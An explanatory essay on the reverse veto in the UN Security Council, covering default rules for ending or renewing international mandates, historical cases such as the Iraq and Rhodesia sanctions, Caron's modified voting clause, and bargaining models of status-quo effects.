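# The reverse veto and default rules for renewing or ending international mandates

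## How international mandates continue or end

An international mandate is a power or task that states give to an international body, mission or sanctions regime, such as keeping the peace along a ceasefire line or overseeing an arms embargo. Every mandate has a default rule, which determines what happens if the members make no decision. An open-ended mandate continues until the members decide to end it, while a mandate with a sunset clause ends on a set date unless they vote to renew it. Where a simple majority decides everything, the choice between these rules is mostly a matter of convenience, because the same majority can repeal an open-ended mandate or renew an expiring one. The choice matters far more in a body where one member can block a decision.

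### One embargo under two default rules

In a hypothetical council of fifteen states, five members hold a veto, which lets any one of them block a decision that the others want. The council has placed an arms embargo on a country at war. A few years later, fourteen members want to end the embargo, and one veto holder wants to keep it.

Suppose the embargo has no end date. If the fourteen propose a resolution to lift it and the last member votes no, the embargo stays. International lawyers call this a reverse veto, a name that goes back to a 1993 article by David Caron. The term describes a member using its veto to stop the body from ending or changing a measure already in force. If the council had instead adopted the embargo for twelve months, the fourteen would only have to wait for it to expire. Its one remaining supporter could propose a renewal, but would have only its own vote for it.

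In the opposite case, fourteen members want to keep the embargo and one veto holder wants to end it. If the embargo has no end date, it continues, because lifting it requires a resolution and no other member will vote for one. If it has an end date, the veto holder can block the resolution to extend it, which is called a renewal veto, and the embargo lapses even though the other fourteen members voted to keep it.

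A sunset clause lets one state end an embargo that fourteen others want to keep, just as an open-ended embargo lets one state prolong it when fourteen others want it to end. The example alone therefore does not make a case for end dates.

The UN sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s closely resembled the open-ended mandate in the example. The Middle East Research and Information Project (MERIP 1995) reported that each permanent member of the Security Council had a reverse veto over the sanctions, because nobody could modify them until all five judged, each by its own reading, that Iraq had met the Council's aims. The legal scholar Jean Galbraith (2015) writes in *Ending Security Council Resolutions* that the United States used this power to prevent any easing of the sanctions.

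### How the Security Council votes

The unnamed council in the example is the UN Security Council. Its permanent members are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the UN General Assembly elects the other ten members for two-year terms. Under Article 27(3) of the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, any decision that isn't procedural needs nine votes in favour, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members".

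In practice, the Council has never required all five permanent members to vote yes, though a literal reading of those words would. As Galbraith notes, citing a 1971 opinion of the International Court of Justice on Namibia, a resolution passes with nine votes in favour and no permanent member against, even if some permanent members abstain. A permanent member's absence doesn't block a resolution either, according to *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019) by Security Council Report, a research group that follows the Council's work. The holdout in the embargo example can therefore abstain and let the repeal pass with fourteen votes, without having to endorse it. In principle, nine elected members could pass a resolution while all five permanent members abstained.

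A blocking group is the smallest set of members whose refusal stops a decision. On the Security Council, a single permanent member can be a blocking group, but elected members can block a decision only if seven of them refuse, because that leaves at most eight votes in favour.

This is enough to say exactly when the default rule matters. Suppose all fifteen members vote, some to keep the embargo and the rest to end it:

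- An open-ended embargo ends only if at least nine members want it ended and no permanent member wants to keep it.
- An embargo with a sunset clause survives only if at least nine members want to keep it and no permanent member wants it ended.

If neither camp can pass a resolution, the default rule determines the outcome. This happens whenever the permanent members disagree, whatever the ten elected members think. It can also happen when all five permanent members agree. For example, if only three elected members join them, they have eight of the nine votes they need.

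Two exceptions to the veto do little to help end sanctions that a permanent member wants to keep. Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only from certain decisions about settling disputes peacefully. The Council imposes sanctions under a different chapter of the Charter, so a permanent member may vote on sanctions that concern its own dispute. The veto also does not apply to procedural votes, which pass with the support of any nine members. According to Security Council Report, the Council treats a vote to remove an item from the list of matters before it as procedural. But lifting an embargo is a substantive decision, so if nine members removed the subject from the list over a permanent member's objection, the embargo would still be in force.

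Voting records make it hard to tell how often a reverse veto has kept a measure in force. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) gives a total of 320 vetoes on 264 drafts and amendments from the UN's founding to the end of 2025. That total leaves out what diplomats call hidden or pocket vetoes, where members never put a draft to the vote because they expect a permanent member to block it. Members may well hold back a proposal to end a measure when they know a permanent member objects, so the recorded vetoes probably understate the reverse veto's effect by an unknown amount.

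### A Charter with no rule for endings

The Charter sets out how the Council starts a measure. Under Article 39, the Council determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting trade or communications, or use force under Article 42 if those measures are inadequate. None of these articles contains a rule on when a measure stops.

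Despite the gap, Galbraith considers it clear that the Council can put an end date in a resolution and can vote to end one it has already passed. If a resolution has no end date and nobody can show that it has legally expired, it stays in force until the Council passes another resolution to end it, which needs nine votes and no veto like any other. The reverse veto follows from applying Article 27(3) to resolutions that end measures as well as those that start them, though no article of the Charter provides for it as such.

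The reasons the great powers gave for the veto in 1945 fit starting a mandate better than ending one. In a joint statement at the San Francisco conference, quoted by Security Council Report, the sponsoring governments argued that permanent members could not be expected to accept an obligation to act because of a decision "in which they had not concurred". A vote to lift an embargo obliges nobody to act. A permanent member might reply that it made concessions to get the embargo and should have a say in giving it up. That argument has some force, but it differs from the one made at San Francisco.

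Amending Article 27 is unrealistic because it requires a two-thirds vote of the General Assembly and then ratification by two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Council members who want a different default rule therefore have to write it into the resolution that creates the measure, and they have more than two rules to choose from.

### The main default rules

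Every row of the table except the last applies to a body that votes as the Security Council does. The examples in the last row come from committees that normally decide by consensus.

| Default rule | If nobody acts | Who must act to change that | Who can block the change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | The mandate continues | Nine members, voting to end it | Any permanent member, or any seven members | Sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s |
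| Open-ended with review | The mandate continues, and members discuss it from time to time | Nine members, voting to end it | Any permanent member, or any seven members | Sanctions on Libya, Resolution 1970 (2011) |
| Sunset clause | The mandate ends on the set date | Nine members, voting to renew it | Any permanent member, or any seven members | Sanctions on Côte d'Ivoire, Resolution 1572 (2004) |
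| Trigger termination | The mandate continues | The actor named in the clause, once the conditions hold | The named actor, by holding back; other members only if the clause gives them a way | Sanctions on the former Yugoslavia, Resolution 1021 (1995) |
| Reverse consensus | The proposed decision takes effect | All members together, agreeing to reject it | Any single member | Some Security Council sanctions committees |

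The rows for open-ended mandates with and without review have the same default. A promise to review obliges the members to talk, but the mandate continues if they adopt no resolution. The wording of a review clause can obscure this. In Resolution 1591 of 2005, on Sudan, the Council said it was ready to consider changing or ending the sanctions, either when its sanctions committee recommended it or after twelve months. Boon (2014), in *Terminating Security Council Sanctions*, classes this as a more discretionary kind of sunset clause. By the test used here, it is a review clause, because the sanctions would stay in place if the Council took no action for twelve months.

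Boon found that Council sanctions most often had a time limit, usually of twelve months, and that whether to set one had long divided the permanent members. The United States and the United Kingdom worried that end dates would weaken their leverage, because the target would no longer expect to have to meet every demand. China, France and Russia replied that the Council could always extend the sanctions if the target failed to comply. But any permanent member can veto an extension, and China and Russia have both cast vetoes in recent decades. Boon records that opponents of time limits feared the threat of a veto at every renewal.

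A trigger termination lets a measure end without an ordinary vote. According to Galbraith, its drafters must decide who can trigger it, what standard that actor must apply, and how long the measure lasts afterwards. Under Resolution 1021, sanctions would end a fixed period after the Secretary-General reported that Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia had signed the Dayton peace agreement. This required no further vote that could be vetoed. The snapback clause in the 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear programme went much further, because a single state could trigger it.

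A badly chosen condition can make a trigger useless. In Resolution 1267 (1999), the Council decided to end certain sanctions on the Taliban once the Secretary-General reported that they had handed over Osama bin Laden. Galbraith observes that bin Laden's death made this impossible. When a trigger can no longer work, the underlying default rule applies, which for an open-ended measure means the reverse veto.

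Reverse consensus is the least familiar of the five. The Council's sanctions committees normally decide by consensus, so one objection is enough to block a decision. Sievers and Daws (2015) explain in *Will the Iran Plan of Action “snapback” provision have a wider impact* that, to avoid paralysis, some committees have at times treated a proposal as adopted unless the whole committee agreed to reject it. They call the practice negative consensus and add that it is not widespread. One supporter is enough to carry a proposal under this rule, so its effect on a mandate depends on whether the proposal is to end a measure or to continue it.

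### Treaties: leaving and ending

A Security Council resolution is a decision taken within an existing organisation. International organisations themselves usually rest on treaties, which end under different rules. The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets out the general ones. Under Article 54, a treaty can end as its own provisions allow, or at any time if all the parties consent after consulting any other states that have accepted the treaty. The Convention also provides grounds for ending a treaty in special cases, such as a serious breach by another party.

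If a treaty has no clause on how it ends, all parties must ordinarily agree to end it. A mandate created by such a treaty among forty states is open-ended, and each state, however small, can veto its closure.

This is tolerable because a state may be able to leave. Article 54 covers both withdrawal, which frees one state from the treaty and leaves the others in it, and termination, which ends the treaty for everyone. Galbraith points out that exit clauses typically give each state only the right to withdraw, not to terminate the treaty. Under Article 55, unless the treaty provides otherwise, it does not end merely because the number of parties drops below the number needed to bring it into force. If a treaty among twenty states needed ten ratifications to enter into force and twelve states later left, the other eight would still have a treaty.

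Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may not withdraw from a treaty that has no provision on termination or withdrawal unless the parties can be shown to have intended to allow it, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. Even then, the state must give at least twelve months' notice. Negotiators who leave the subject out therefore make the treaty hard to end and possibly hard to leave.

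Security Council resolutions are harder to leave than most treaties. UN members agree in Article 25 of the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, so a state that no longer supports an embargo cannot withdraw from it while it remains in force. The state has to get the embargo ended, which is why a veto over ending it matters so much. Under a treaty with an exit clause, a dissatisfied member can leave a mandate it cannot end. How useful this is depends on what the members share. If they have only exchanged promises, the departing member is freed from its obligations. If they have pooled money, staff and equipment in one place, it may have to abandon its share. If that member pays for most of the project or hosts the site, its departure could also end the project without a vote.

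### A joint AGI body

A joint AGI body would be an organisation through which several governments together develop or control artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. None exists as of early December 2026, though there are published drafts. The closest is the European Future AI Lab, a public-private venture to work on advanced models. It should start operating in the second quarter of 2027 with over €1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The World AI Cooperation Organisation, whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in July, has a wider membership, but its purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). A joint AGI body would have a default rule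 even if its founders didn't write one. If they set it up by a treaty with no clause on ending or leaving, Article 54 would let any one of them keep it legally in existence, and under Article 56 the others might not even have the right to withdraw.

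## Legal analysis of the reverse veto

The Charter has no article on ending a Council measure, so lawyers have inferred who may end one from the voting rule, the Council's practice and their own views of what a resolution is for. David Caron's 1993 article on the legitimacy of the Council's authority after the Cold War is still the main treatment of the question. Galbraith noted in 2015 that few other scholars had examined whether the Council may use special procedures, other than end dates, to end its resolutions.

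### Caron's argument

Caron examined how the veto can prolong Council action, whereas most complaints about the veto concern the action it blocks. In his view, a resolution with no end date does not expire by itself, so one permanent member can use the reverse veto to keep the result of a single Council vote binding on every UN member for as long as it wishes.

The usual defence of the veto is that the UN should take enforcement action only when all the great powers agree, since action against the will of one of them could fail or set them against each other. The reverse veto inverts this principle by allowing enforcement to continue with the support of only one permanent member, although all five had to acquiesce for it to begin.

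The risk that a target will wait for the coalition against it to weaken is a fair reason to make sanctions hard to end. It doesn't explain why a single member should be able to keep them in place, or why only permanent members should have that power.

Caron wanted the ten elected members to have a real say in whether a measure should continue, and thought this would make the Council's actions more legitimate. Galbraith adds that, in practice, members who know how hard a resolution is to undo may be wary of letting it pass.

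### The Gulf War meetings of February 1991

Caron's example was the Gulf War. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the Council demanded in Resolution 660 that it withdraw. Over the following months the Council imposed trade sanctions and, in Resolution 678, authorized the use of force by states helping Kuwait, without setting an end date for either measure.

On 23 February 1991, more than five weeks into the air war, the UN Security Council met in private. The Council's French record, *Procès-verbal provisoire de la 2977e séance (deuxième partie)* (1991), shows that the Soviet ambassador, Yuli Vorontsov, presented a plan that Iraq had accepted. Under the plan, Iraqi troops would leave Kuwait over 21 days. Once they had left, the reasons for the Council's later resolutions would no longer exist, and those resolutions would lapse.

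The American ambassador, Thomas Pickering, objected to the timetable and the lapse. He replied that members could agree to lift the sanctions only in the Council, and that the world first needed firm assurance that Iraq's intentions were peaceful. He said a withdrawal would leave obligations unmet, because Iraq had not revoked its annexation of Kuwait, as Resolution 662 required, and had not answered the resolutions on its responsibility for illegal acts. He also said that declaring a Council resolution void would be a completely new step, which the Council might consider at the proper time but shouldn't take lightly.

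Two days later Vorontsov brought a message from Saddam Hussein, who had ordered an immediate withdrawal and wanted a ceasefire resolution. Yemen formally proposed one. According to the UN Security Council's *Provisional verbatim record of the two thousand nine hundred and seventy-seventh meeting* (1991), Pickering replied that the United States was still using the force the Council had authorised and saw "no reason to change that approach". The British ambassador, David Hannay, rejected the idea that Iraq could satisfy Resolution 660 and ignore the others. He argued that the resolutions were "a single whole" and that the Council had authorised force to carry out all of them.

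On Hannay's reading, the permission to use force would last until Iraq had met every demand in every resolution. The British Foreign Secretary, Douglas Hurd, took a similar position on sanctions. According to *The Gulf War* in the Los Angeles Times, he declared in Washington that they must remain in effect after the fighting.

Caron concluded from such statements that both sanctions and force would continue until the Council passed a new resolution, which either the United States or the United Kingdom could veto. Even if fourteen members had voted for Yemen's ceasefire proposal, a veto by either country would have left the permission to use force in place. Vorontsov's plan would have avoided the problem by letting the resolutions lapse without a vote. Britain had relied on much the same idea twelve years earlier.

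### Britain and the Rhodesia sanctions

In 1965 the white-minority government of Southern Rhodesia, a British colony, declared independence. The Council found in Resolution 232 of December 1966 that the situation threatened international peace, and in Resolution 253 of 1968 it imposed comprehensive sanctions that all UN members had to apply. The Council acted at Britain's request and set no end date for the sanctions.

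By late 1979, talks at Lancaster House in London were close to a settlement. On 7 November the British government told Parliament that it would let some of its sanctions expire and lift the others as soon as a British governor arrived in the colony. Part of the British sanctions law needed renewal, so Britain's enforcement of an open-ended international measure depended partly on powers with an end date.

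The Council's sanctions committee held an urgent meeting and concluded that only the Council, having imposed the sanctions, had the right to lift them. Its Nigerian chairman, Blankson (1979), reported this conclusion to the Council in *Letter dated 9 November 1979 from the Chairman*. Britain dissociated itself from the statement, and the United States declined to take part because of the talks in London. France and Portugal entered reservations, and Norway had no instructions.

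The governor reached the colony on 12 December. The same day the British ambassador, Anthony Parsons, set out his government's case in a letter to the Council's president, which the United Nations circulated as *Letter dated 12 December 1979 from the Permanent Representative* (1979). He argued that the Council had imposed the sanctions because of a threat to peace, and that the threat had gone now that the rebellion was over, so the sanctions had achieved their purpose. In his view, members had therefore "discharged" their obligations under Article 25, and Britain was ending its measures.

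Two days later, Madagascar's ambassador, Blaise Rabetafika, replied for the African states in *Letter dated 14 December 1979 from the Permanent Representative of Madagascar* (1979). He called the British action "completely unacceptable and illegal", arguing that only the Council could revoke Resolution 253. He also disputed the facts, saying that the parties hadn't laid down their arms and that a state of war still existed and threatened international peace. The Soviet Union denounced the British decision in its *Letter dated 21 December 1979 from the Permanent Representative* (1979).

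On that same day, 21 December, the Council adopted *Security Council resolution 460 (1979)*, which cited the Lancaster House agreement, called on members to terminate their measures against Southern Rhodesia, and dissolved the sanctions committee. The UN library's entry for *Resolution 460 (1979)* records thirteen votes in favour, none against and two abstentions. Any permanent member could have kept the sanctions legally in force by voting no, but despite its objections, the Soviet Union did not vote against the resolution.

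Both sides could accept the wording. The African states could argue that the Council would not have needed to act if the sanctions had already lapsed. Britain could reply that the Council had only asked other states to do what Britain had done nine days earlier. The Council did not rule on whether Britain had broken its obligations in those nine days. It commended members, particularly the neighbouring "front-line" states, for applying the sanctions in accordance with Article 25. This fits the African view slightly better, but the commendation concerned past compliance and does not establish when the duty ended.

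### Does a measure lapse when its purpose is met?

The British argument has some appeal. Under Article 39 the Council needs at least a threat to the peace before it can order sanctions, and if the threat has gone, it is hard to justify making states continue to apply them. A rule that sanctions expire when the threat ends would also weaken the reverse veto, since a permanent member couldn't prolong a measure that had already expired.

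Somebody still has to decide whether the purpose has been met. If all the Council's members agree that it has, they can pass a resolution and hardly need the theory. The theory matters only when members disagree, and it gives them no way to settle the disagreement. In the same week, for example, Parsons saw the rebellion in the country as over, while Rabetafika saw a war there that was still going on.

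If each state may judge for itself, the theory also does far more than remove one permanent member's power to keep sanctions in force through the reverse veto. Any UN member, including the target's main trading partner, could stop applying sanctions on the ground that they had worked.

The great powers have not applied the lapse theory consistently. Britain and the Soviet Union each accepted it when they wanted the measures to end. In 1979 Britain decided for itself that the sanctions had done their job, and the Soviet Union objected. In 1991 the Soviet Union presented a plan under which resolutions would lapse once Iraq withdrew, and Britain insisted that Iraq meet every outstanding demand. The Soviet Union could reply that Vorontsov had at least brought his plan to the Council, and Britain that Iraq had plainly not met all its obligations.

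The International Court of Justice came closest to ruling on whether an open-ended resolution can lapse without a Council decision in its 2010 advisory opinion on Kosovo. The Court treated Resolution 1244 of 1999 as still in force in 2008, noting that it had no termination clause and that the Council had not repealed it. The Court was not deciding whether the resolution had fulfilled its purpose, but its reasoning makes it hard to argue that a resolution can lapse without the Council saying so. The safer view is Caron's, that a measure with no end date continues until the Council ends it, unless the Council has provided another way for it to end.

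### The modified voting clause

Caron's article, quoted in *The Security Council Resolution on the Iran Deal* (Galbraith, 2015), proposed a way around the reverse veto. The Council could include in a resolution "a modified voting procedure for future use in terminating the action taken". For instance, a resolution imposing an embargo might provide that the embargo ends once any twelve members vote to end it. Each permanent member could still veto the original resolution, but none could block the end of the embargo alone.

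Caron had a recent precedent in the UN Compensation Commission, which the Council set up in Resolution 692 of May 1991 to handle claims against Iraq for losses from its invasion of Kuwait. The commission's governing body had the same fifteen member states as the Council, but most of its decisions needed only nine votes and no state had a veto. The permanent members had thus agreed to give up their veto over decisions about money, some of them contentious.

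The precedent only partly supports the proposal, because the commission was a separate body created by the Council, whereas Article 27 governs votes in the Council itself. A cautious drafter could copy the arrangement by giving a committee of the same fifteen states the power to end an embargo, but that would raise the question of which powers the Council may delegate.

It can also be hard to distinguish ending a measure from amending it. Suppose that twelve members want to keep an arms embargo but lift the trade ban in the same resolution. If the clause covers only the whole resolution, they must keep or end all of it. If it covers separate paragraphs, they can remove paragraphs until what remains is something a permanent member would never have accepted. They could even make the resolution harsher by ending the paragraph that exempts food and medicine. Drafters can reduce the problem by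 listing the paragraphs that members may end and tying each exemption to the ban it qualifies.

Caron also suggested limiting the clause when the Council has authorised force. Galbraith gives two reasons for caution in such cases. If force must stop sixty days after a vote, the states using it may step up their attacks to finish in time. Also, governments with a permissive view of when they may use force might rather act without a resolution than accept one that others can easily end. Galbraith thinks they might still accept a clause with a high threshold, because Council approval would make their action more legitimate.

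### How many votes to require

The effect of the clause depends on how many votes it requires. With fifteen members, the number needed to block a motion is sixteen minus the votes required. If ending a measure takes twelve votes, any four members can prevent it by withholding theirs, because only eleven are left. If it takes thirteen, three are enough. If it takes nine and there is no veto, blocking takes seven. Caron's footnote 134 mistakenly gives six for this last case. If six members refused, the other nine could still pass the motion.

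| Votes needed to end the measure | Smallest blocking group | France, the UK and the US together | China and Russia together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, with the veto (the ordinary rule) | 1 permanent member, or any 7 members | Can block | Can block |
| 9, without a veto | 7 | Need four more members | Need five more members |
| 12 | 4 | Need one more member | Need two more members |
| 13 | 3 | Can block | Need one more member |
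| 14 | 2 | Can block | Can block |

Raising the threshold from twelve votes to thirteen lets the three Western permanent members block the ending of a measure by themselves. Because there are only ten elected members, a twelve-vote rule requires at least two permanent members to agree to an ending. Under a nine-vote rule without a veto, elected members could end a measure against the wishes of all five permanent members. A permanent member is therefore much more likely to accept the twelve-vote rule.

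Abstentions by permanent members would matter more than they do now, because under a clause that requires a fixed number of votes in favour, abstaining has the same effect as voting no. Resolution 460, with its two abstentions, would have only just met a threshold of thirteen votes.

The threshold also affects what the clause could have achieved in Iraq. Resolution 678 had no end date, and the United States relied on it in 2003 as part of its legal case for invading. Galbraith thinks that, with a modified voting clause, the Council would presumably have ended the resolution before then. That is plausible if members had voted in the 1990s. By early 2003 it would have been harder, because the United Kingdom, Spain and Bulgaria sat on the Council and supported the United States, and four members are just enough to block under a twelve-vote rule.

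### Objections to the clause

One legal objection is that a permanent member cannot waive in advance the veto that Article 27(3) gives it. Caron and Galbraith both answer by comparing the clause to an end date. The Council may decide that an embargo ends on 1 January, so it may also decide that the embargo ends when twelve members vote to end it. On this view no permanent member waives its veto, because each can use it when the Council adopts the resolution containing the clause. The later vote only fulfils a condition they have all already accepted.

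The disagreement is about whether that later vote is a new decision of the Council or only an event that the earlier decision made decisive. American constitutional law shows that the comparison with a date can be challenged. Congress used to give powers to the executive while keeping the right to cancel them by a vote of one house, or of both houses without the president's signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court held this unconstitutional because it bypassed the Constitution's procedure for making law.

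Galbraith discusses the case and considers the Charter more flexible, because it has no rule on ending mandates and the Council already interprets the Charter's voting rule loosely when permanent members abstain. That interpretation has lasted for decades, but it concerns a permanent member's choice at the time of a vote, and a clause that binds the member years later goes further.

The legal scholar Danesh Sarooshi takes the stricter view that the Charter's founders always meant the permanent members to be able to veto a finding that a threat to peace had ended, and that the Council cannot delegate this power. Galbraith replies that ending an extraordinary measure is a more modest power than starting one. She also argues that Sarooshi's rule would cover only the finding about the threat, so members could still lift an embargo without declaring the threat over, perhaps because the embargo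 wasn't working. Sarooshi concedes some tension with practice, because the American-led UN Command concluded the Korean armistice without further approval from the Council.

Galbraith has the stronger argument, in part because almost everyone accepts end dates, which can also end a measure while a threat persists and a permanent member wants to continue. But few scholars have taken part in the debate, and no court has ruled on such a clause.

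Other critics may worry less about whether the clause is legal than about whether it helps the target. A state under sanctions could try to split the Council by offering contracts or partial concessions to enough members to win the vote. Caron intended the clause to require a supermajority, which makes this harder because the target would have to win over twelve members. That would still be easier than ending an ordinary open-ended mandate, where every permanent member must at least acquiesce. With a sunset clause, however, the target would need only one permanent member to veto the renewal. Anyone who rejects Caron's clause because it would help the target ought to find sunset clauses more worrying.

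### Has the Council adopted such a clause?

Galbraith recounts that Caron described the idea to a lawyer at a permanent member's mission and got a "quick and dismissive" reaction. The Council has not adopted the idea, but in July 2015 Galbraith wrote that its new resolution on Iran contained "something resembling" Caron's suggestion. Her later article stresses that Caron wanted a large majority to be able to end a measure, while the resolution's snapback clause gave that power to single states.

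Other near-precedents give the decision to an official or a small group. In Resolution 943 of 1994, for example, the Council suspended some sanctions for 100 days on condition that two international mediators certified certain facts. The suspension would end if the Secretary-General made certain findings. None of Galbraith's examples lets a supermajority of the Council end a measure over a permanent member's objection, and no later resolution appears to do so.

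Politics may explain this better than law does. A permanent member that strongly supports a measure has no reason to give up its reverse veto. One with doubts can ask for an end date, which lets it stop the measure alone, whereas under Caron's clause it would need the support of eleven other members. The elected members would gain most from the clause but have the least power to insist on it. After 2000 the Council relied increasingly on time limits.

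### Legal force and compliance

Legal analysis can establish who may lawfully end a measure, but not how states will behave while it lasts. Resolution 253 legally bound every UN member for eleven years. Yet according to Mlambo's *Sanctions on Rhodesia and International Response, 1965 to 1979*, most countries broke the Rhodesia sanctions or did little to enforce them, including some of the governments that had led the effort to impose them.

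## Bargaining models and laboratory experiments on default rules

A member with a veto can often get its way without using it, because the other members know the fallback outcome, which is what they will be left with if the talks fail. The fallback is the existing mandate if it is open-ended, and no mandate if it is about to expire. Most formal work on the subject concerns national budgets and legislatures, where the same problem arises because a certain group has to consent before anything changes.

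### The agenda-setter model

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled a public agency that proposes a budget to local voters, who can only accept or reject it. The agency wants the largest budget it can get. If the voters reject the proposal, spending goes to a level fixed by law, which may be zero. The model has a single vote in which everybody takes part, and the agency knows what each voter wants.

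A voter accepts any budget that is at least as good as the fallback, so a bad fallback makes voters accept budgets they dislike. As long as the fallback is below the median voter's ideal budget, lowering it further can raise the budget that passes but cannot reduce it. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more the department can get voters to spend on the new one, even if a cheaper bridge would suit all of them better.

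Romer and Rosenthal applied this to a bill then before the US Congress, which would have made federal programmes expire unless Congress reauthorised them at least every five years. Its supporters wanted to get rid of outdated programmes. Romer and Rosenthal warned that the threat of a zero budget might help agencies get more money for programmes that a majority would never let expire. They thought a fallback above zero would control spending better in such cases.

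The argument depends on the agency's monopoly over proposals. If legislators can freely propose alternatives, they don't have to choose between an inflated budget and nothing. For an international mandate, it therefore matters who drafts the renewal and whether other members can realistically amend it.

### Three members and one veto

Suppose three states, Low, Middle and High, run a monitoring mission whose size is measured from 0 (no mission) to 10 and is now 7. Low's ideal size is 2, Middle's is 5 and High's is 9, and each state prefers sizes closer to its ideal. One state drafts a single proposal, which needs two votes to pass. If one of the states has a veto, that state must also agree. An indifferent state votes yes.

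If the mission is open-ended, the fallback is 7. Low accepts any size from 0 to 7, Middle any size from 3 to 7, and High any size from 7 to 10. When High has the veto, no change can pass even though both other states want a smaller mission, which is the reverse veto.

If the mission is about to expire, the fallback is size 0. Low now accepts sizes up to 4, because 4 is as far from its ideal as 0 is. Middle and High accept anything up to 10. High's veto has become useless, because High prefers a mission of any size to none.

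The last three columns of the table give the size of the mission that results when each state drafts the proposal.

| Veto holder | Fallback | Sizes that can pass | Low drafts | Middle drafts | High drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7 | 3 to 7 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 to 10 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| High | 7 | Only 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| High | 0 | 0 to 10 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Low | 7 | 3 to 7 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
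| Low | 0 | 0 to 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

High's veto changes the result only if the mission is open-ended, and Low's veto only if the mission has an end date. If Low has the veto, it does better with an end date, whoever drafts the proposal. Middle's preference is less predictable. If Low has the veto and High drafts, Middle prefers an end date, because a mission of 4 is closer to its ideal than one of 7.

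An end date can also backfire on the states that want a smaller mission, as in this small example of the problem Romer and Rosenthal warned about. If High drafts the renewal, it can propose 9, and Middle will vote for it because 9 is still better than no mission. Low and Middle would both have been better off with the open-ended mission of 7.

The mission survives in all of these cases because even Low prefers a small mission to none. It would end if Low had the veto and the states could vote only on extending it unchanged. Low would reject 7, leaving all three with 0, although they all prefer 2 to 0. So when members can amend a renewal, the threat of a veto should normally lead to a smaller mandate. If a mandate still lapses, the veto holder may want no mandate at all, or somebody may have misjudged what the others would accept.

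### More vetoes, fewer changes

The political scientist George Tsebelis developed the general theory of such situations, most fully in the 2002 book *Veto Players*. A veto player is anyone who must agree before a change can happen. Tsebelis's main claim is that change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows or their preferences move further apart, because fewer alternatives to the fallback satisfy all of them.

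If all three states in the example have a veto, a fallback between 2 and 9 cannot change, since any move would take the mission further from either Low's ideal or High's. From a fallback of 0, they can still agree on any size up to 4. Giving a veto to a fourth state with an ideal of 6 would make no difference, because that state accepts every change that Low and High both accept. If the fourth state's ideal were 1, it would reject any size above 2 when the fallback is 0.

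For the Security Council, this means that the distance between the positions of the two most opposed permanent members matters more than the number of permanent members. It also means that extra vetoes protect the fallback, whatever that is. The claim that vetoes produce stability is therefore only partly right for a mandate with an end date, because the fallback is expiry.

A veto also affects whether a good fallback helps a player. In *Legislative bargaining with heterogeneous disagreement values*, Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2018) studied talks that may break down, leaving each player with a different fallback. When everyone has to agree, a player with a better fallback can expect a larger share. Under majority rules, a better fallback can reduce a player's share, because the others must offer that player more for its vote and may form a majority without it. In the same way, the other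 members of the Security Council may leave out an elected member that could easily live without a mandate, but not a permanent member that is prepared to use its veto.

### When today's decision becomes tomorrow's fallback

These calculations treat every vote as the last. But when members create an open-ended mandate, they also set the fallback for all later votes on it. *Dynamic collective choice with endogenous status quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2016) analyses how members vote when they take this into account. An earlier draft with the same title (Dziuda and Loeper, 2011) includes a numerical example and an argument for sunset clauses.

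In the basic model, two members choose in each period between two policies, which here can stand for having a mandate and not having one. Both must consent to any change of policy. Circumstances vary, so the mandate is sometimes useful and sometimes harmful, but one member always values it more than the other. The members look ahead, and their votes depend only on current conditions, not on past votes.

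In the numerical example, the mandate is worth 1 on average to the keen member and 0.01 to the lukewarm one. In each period, a random shock raises or lowers both values equally. A member gains the current value if the mandate is in force and loses the same amount if it isn't. Both members value the next period at 95% of the present one.

The two members' interests conflict in 34% of periods, but they vote differently in 77%. The lukewarm member agrees to start a mandate only when its current value to that member is above 0.8. The keen member agrees to end one only when its current value to that member is below about −1.25. Both members would benefit from a mandate in about half of all periods, but at these thresholds the lukewarm one would agree to start it in only about a fifth. Both would be better off without a mandate in 16% of periods, but they would agree to end it in only about 1%.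 Once the process settles, the mandate is in force about 95% of the time.

Although the lukewarm member slightly favours the mandate on average, it turns down a mandate that would help it now to avoid being stuck with one later. It does this because the fallback matters only when the two members disagree, and whenever they do, the lukewarm member is the one that wants no mandate. The keen member keeps a mandate that is currently harmful because it may be unable to get it back.

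This caution reinforces itself, because a member who expects the other to be stubborn also expects a bad fallback to last longer, and so has more reason to be stubborn too. According to Dziuda and Loeper, members who are patient enough can reach complete gridlock even if their preferences are almost the same.

### What an automatic end date changes

If every mandate expires after one period, a vote no longer affects the next period's fallback. Members can then vote on whether the mandate is useful at the time, and in the example they disagree in only 34% of periods. In their draft, Dziuda and Loeper argue for sunset clauses because they let a hesitant member agree to a measure in an emergency without worrying that another member will keep it in force afterwards.

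The keen member may still reject automatic expiry. Given the thresholds in the example, each member averages about 0.8 per period in the long run with automatic expiry. With an open-ended mandate, the keen member averages about 1.0 and the lukewarm member about 0.1. Expiry raises the total considerably, but a keen member would need some compensation to accept it. Dziuda and Loeper acknowledge that their result concerns joint welfare and doesn't show that each member gains.

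The model's general result is that members can do at least as well in total with a default that does not depend on past votes, provided that somebody has chosen it well for current conditions. That default could be that the measure resumes, so the result does not imply that the default should always be expiry. If conditions come in long phases and one fixed default has to cover all of them, an open-ended rule can be slightly better, because members move to a suitable policy and then stay there.

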